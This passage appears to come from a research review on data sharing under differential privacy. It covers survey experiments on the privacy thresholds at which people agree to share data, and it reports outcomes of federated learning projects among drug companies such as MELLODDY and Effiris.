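risk = 1/[1 + (n − 1)·e^(−ε)].

At ε = 1, that is about 1 in 370 for a dataset of 1,000 people and 1 in 3.7 million for one of 10 million. The researchers then estimated the ε at which participants would be equally likely to share or refuse.

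| People in the dataset | Threshold ε, chat messages | Threshold ε, medical records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.38 | 2.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.58 | 4.02 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.01 | 5.93 |

A zero in the table means that most answers were refusals at any ε. Over all dataset sizes, the threshold was 0.17 for chat messages and 2.09 for medical records. Even the highest threshold is less than half the ε of 13.4 in the heart-risk study.

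The experiment shows that people share more when they believe misuse is less likely. Participants responded to a stated risk, which the formula made smaller for larger datasets, but they never learned how many people were in the dataset. The table therefore doesn't prove that people feel safer when more people join, as in the joining game of Ghosh and Ligett. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants would respond to ε itself, or to news that another 9,000 people had joined.

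The thresholds also can't separate how much participants valued the shared benefit from how much they disliked disclosure. The two should roughly balance at the threshold, so the experiment estimates something like the ratio w/c. The medical threshold was about 12 times the threshold for chat messages. People may consider their messages more private, as Weiss and colleagues conclude, or they may care more about medical research than about a language app. Each participant saw only one scenario, and the scenarios differed in both the kind of data and the benefit.

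A questionnaire would be a poor substitute for such choices. People who reported more concern about privacy had lower thresholds, but the correlation was only −0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. This weakens simulations that base the distribution of privacy values on a survey of stated concern, as those of Sen and colleagues do.

The choices in this experiment were hypothetical too. Chessa and colleagues cite older research in which people valued their data highly in hypothetical situations but gave away real data for discounts or free services. They attribute the difference to how hard it is to understand the consequences of disclosure. If so, choices about real data may not reveal stable weights either.

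People may also react to being given a choice. Chessa and colleagues describe experiments in which simply having privacy controls made people less concerned and led them to disclose more. In another experiment, letting people customise what they shared did not increase the number who agreed to share. In the precision game, the analyst gives everyone this kind of control and assumes that their privacy cost stays the same. If having control lowers the perceived cost, people could report more precisely than the equilibrium predicts, even though they would be no safer.

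### What happened when companies trained together

Drug companies provide the best evidence about organisations. In the European project MELLODDY, ten competitors jointly trained models that predict how molecules behave in biological tests. The data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion test results. Before the project, the lack of a tested platform for keeping competitors' data confidential had held back such work.

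The companies shared only part of the network described in *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*. All partners trained a common *trunk*, and the system combined their updates without revealing any individual update. Each company kept its own *head*, the part that makes predictions for its own tests, so it never had to match its tests with those of competitors. The confidential datasets also stayed with their owners, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*.

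According to *MELLODDY* (2022), all ten companies improved their own models. More training data kept helping, but with diminishing returns, which fits the flattening curve in most of these games. Pejó, who worked on the two-party game, also co-wrote the journal version, *MELLODDY* (2023).

In an interim assessment, *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* measured how often a model could make a prediction with high confidence. The median improvement over models that the companies trained alone was 5.5%, and the largest was 9.7%.

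These gains are consistent with a stand-alone game in which joining beats training alone, but they don't account for the loss of privacy. A company that gained 5.5% might still have been worse off if it valued its secrets highly enough. The ten companies had also chosen to take part, so their results are weak evidence about companies that expected to gain less or feared disclosure more.

The design may also have reduced free-riding. A company needs its own test results to train its own head, and including them in the joint training probably adapts the trunk to its needs, so it has a private reason to contribute, unlike someone who adds one reading to a published average. But a single project with fixed rules can't show what the companies would have done under different ones.

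A second project had mixed results. Lhasa Limited's *Using privacy preserving federated learning to enable pre competitive cross industry knowledge* (2023) reports on Effiris, a system that transfers knowledge from companies' private data to shared models of chemical properties. Effiris succeeded for six of the eight properties the members had prioritised. In a summary comparison, the models' score rose from 0.50 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The share of molecules they could handle grew from 50% to 71%.

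For the other two properties, the main obstacle was a strong bias in all the members' data. Adding more companies with the same bias would not have fixed this. An accuracy curve that depends only on the total number of records, M, would have wrongly predicted a gain.

There is even less evidence about why organisations leave. The Swedish heart-failure project ended after a regulator's review, not after an attack. Valadi and colleagues warn that organisations that misjudge this risk may abandon useful projects or join unsafe ones. In the games' terms, the deciding privacy cost came from a legal assessment, and neither ε nor the number of records would have predicted it.

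None of these studies or projects reports a field test comparing the contributions predicted in equilibrium with what real people or organisations contribute.
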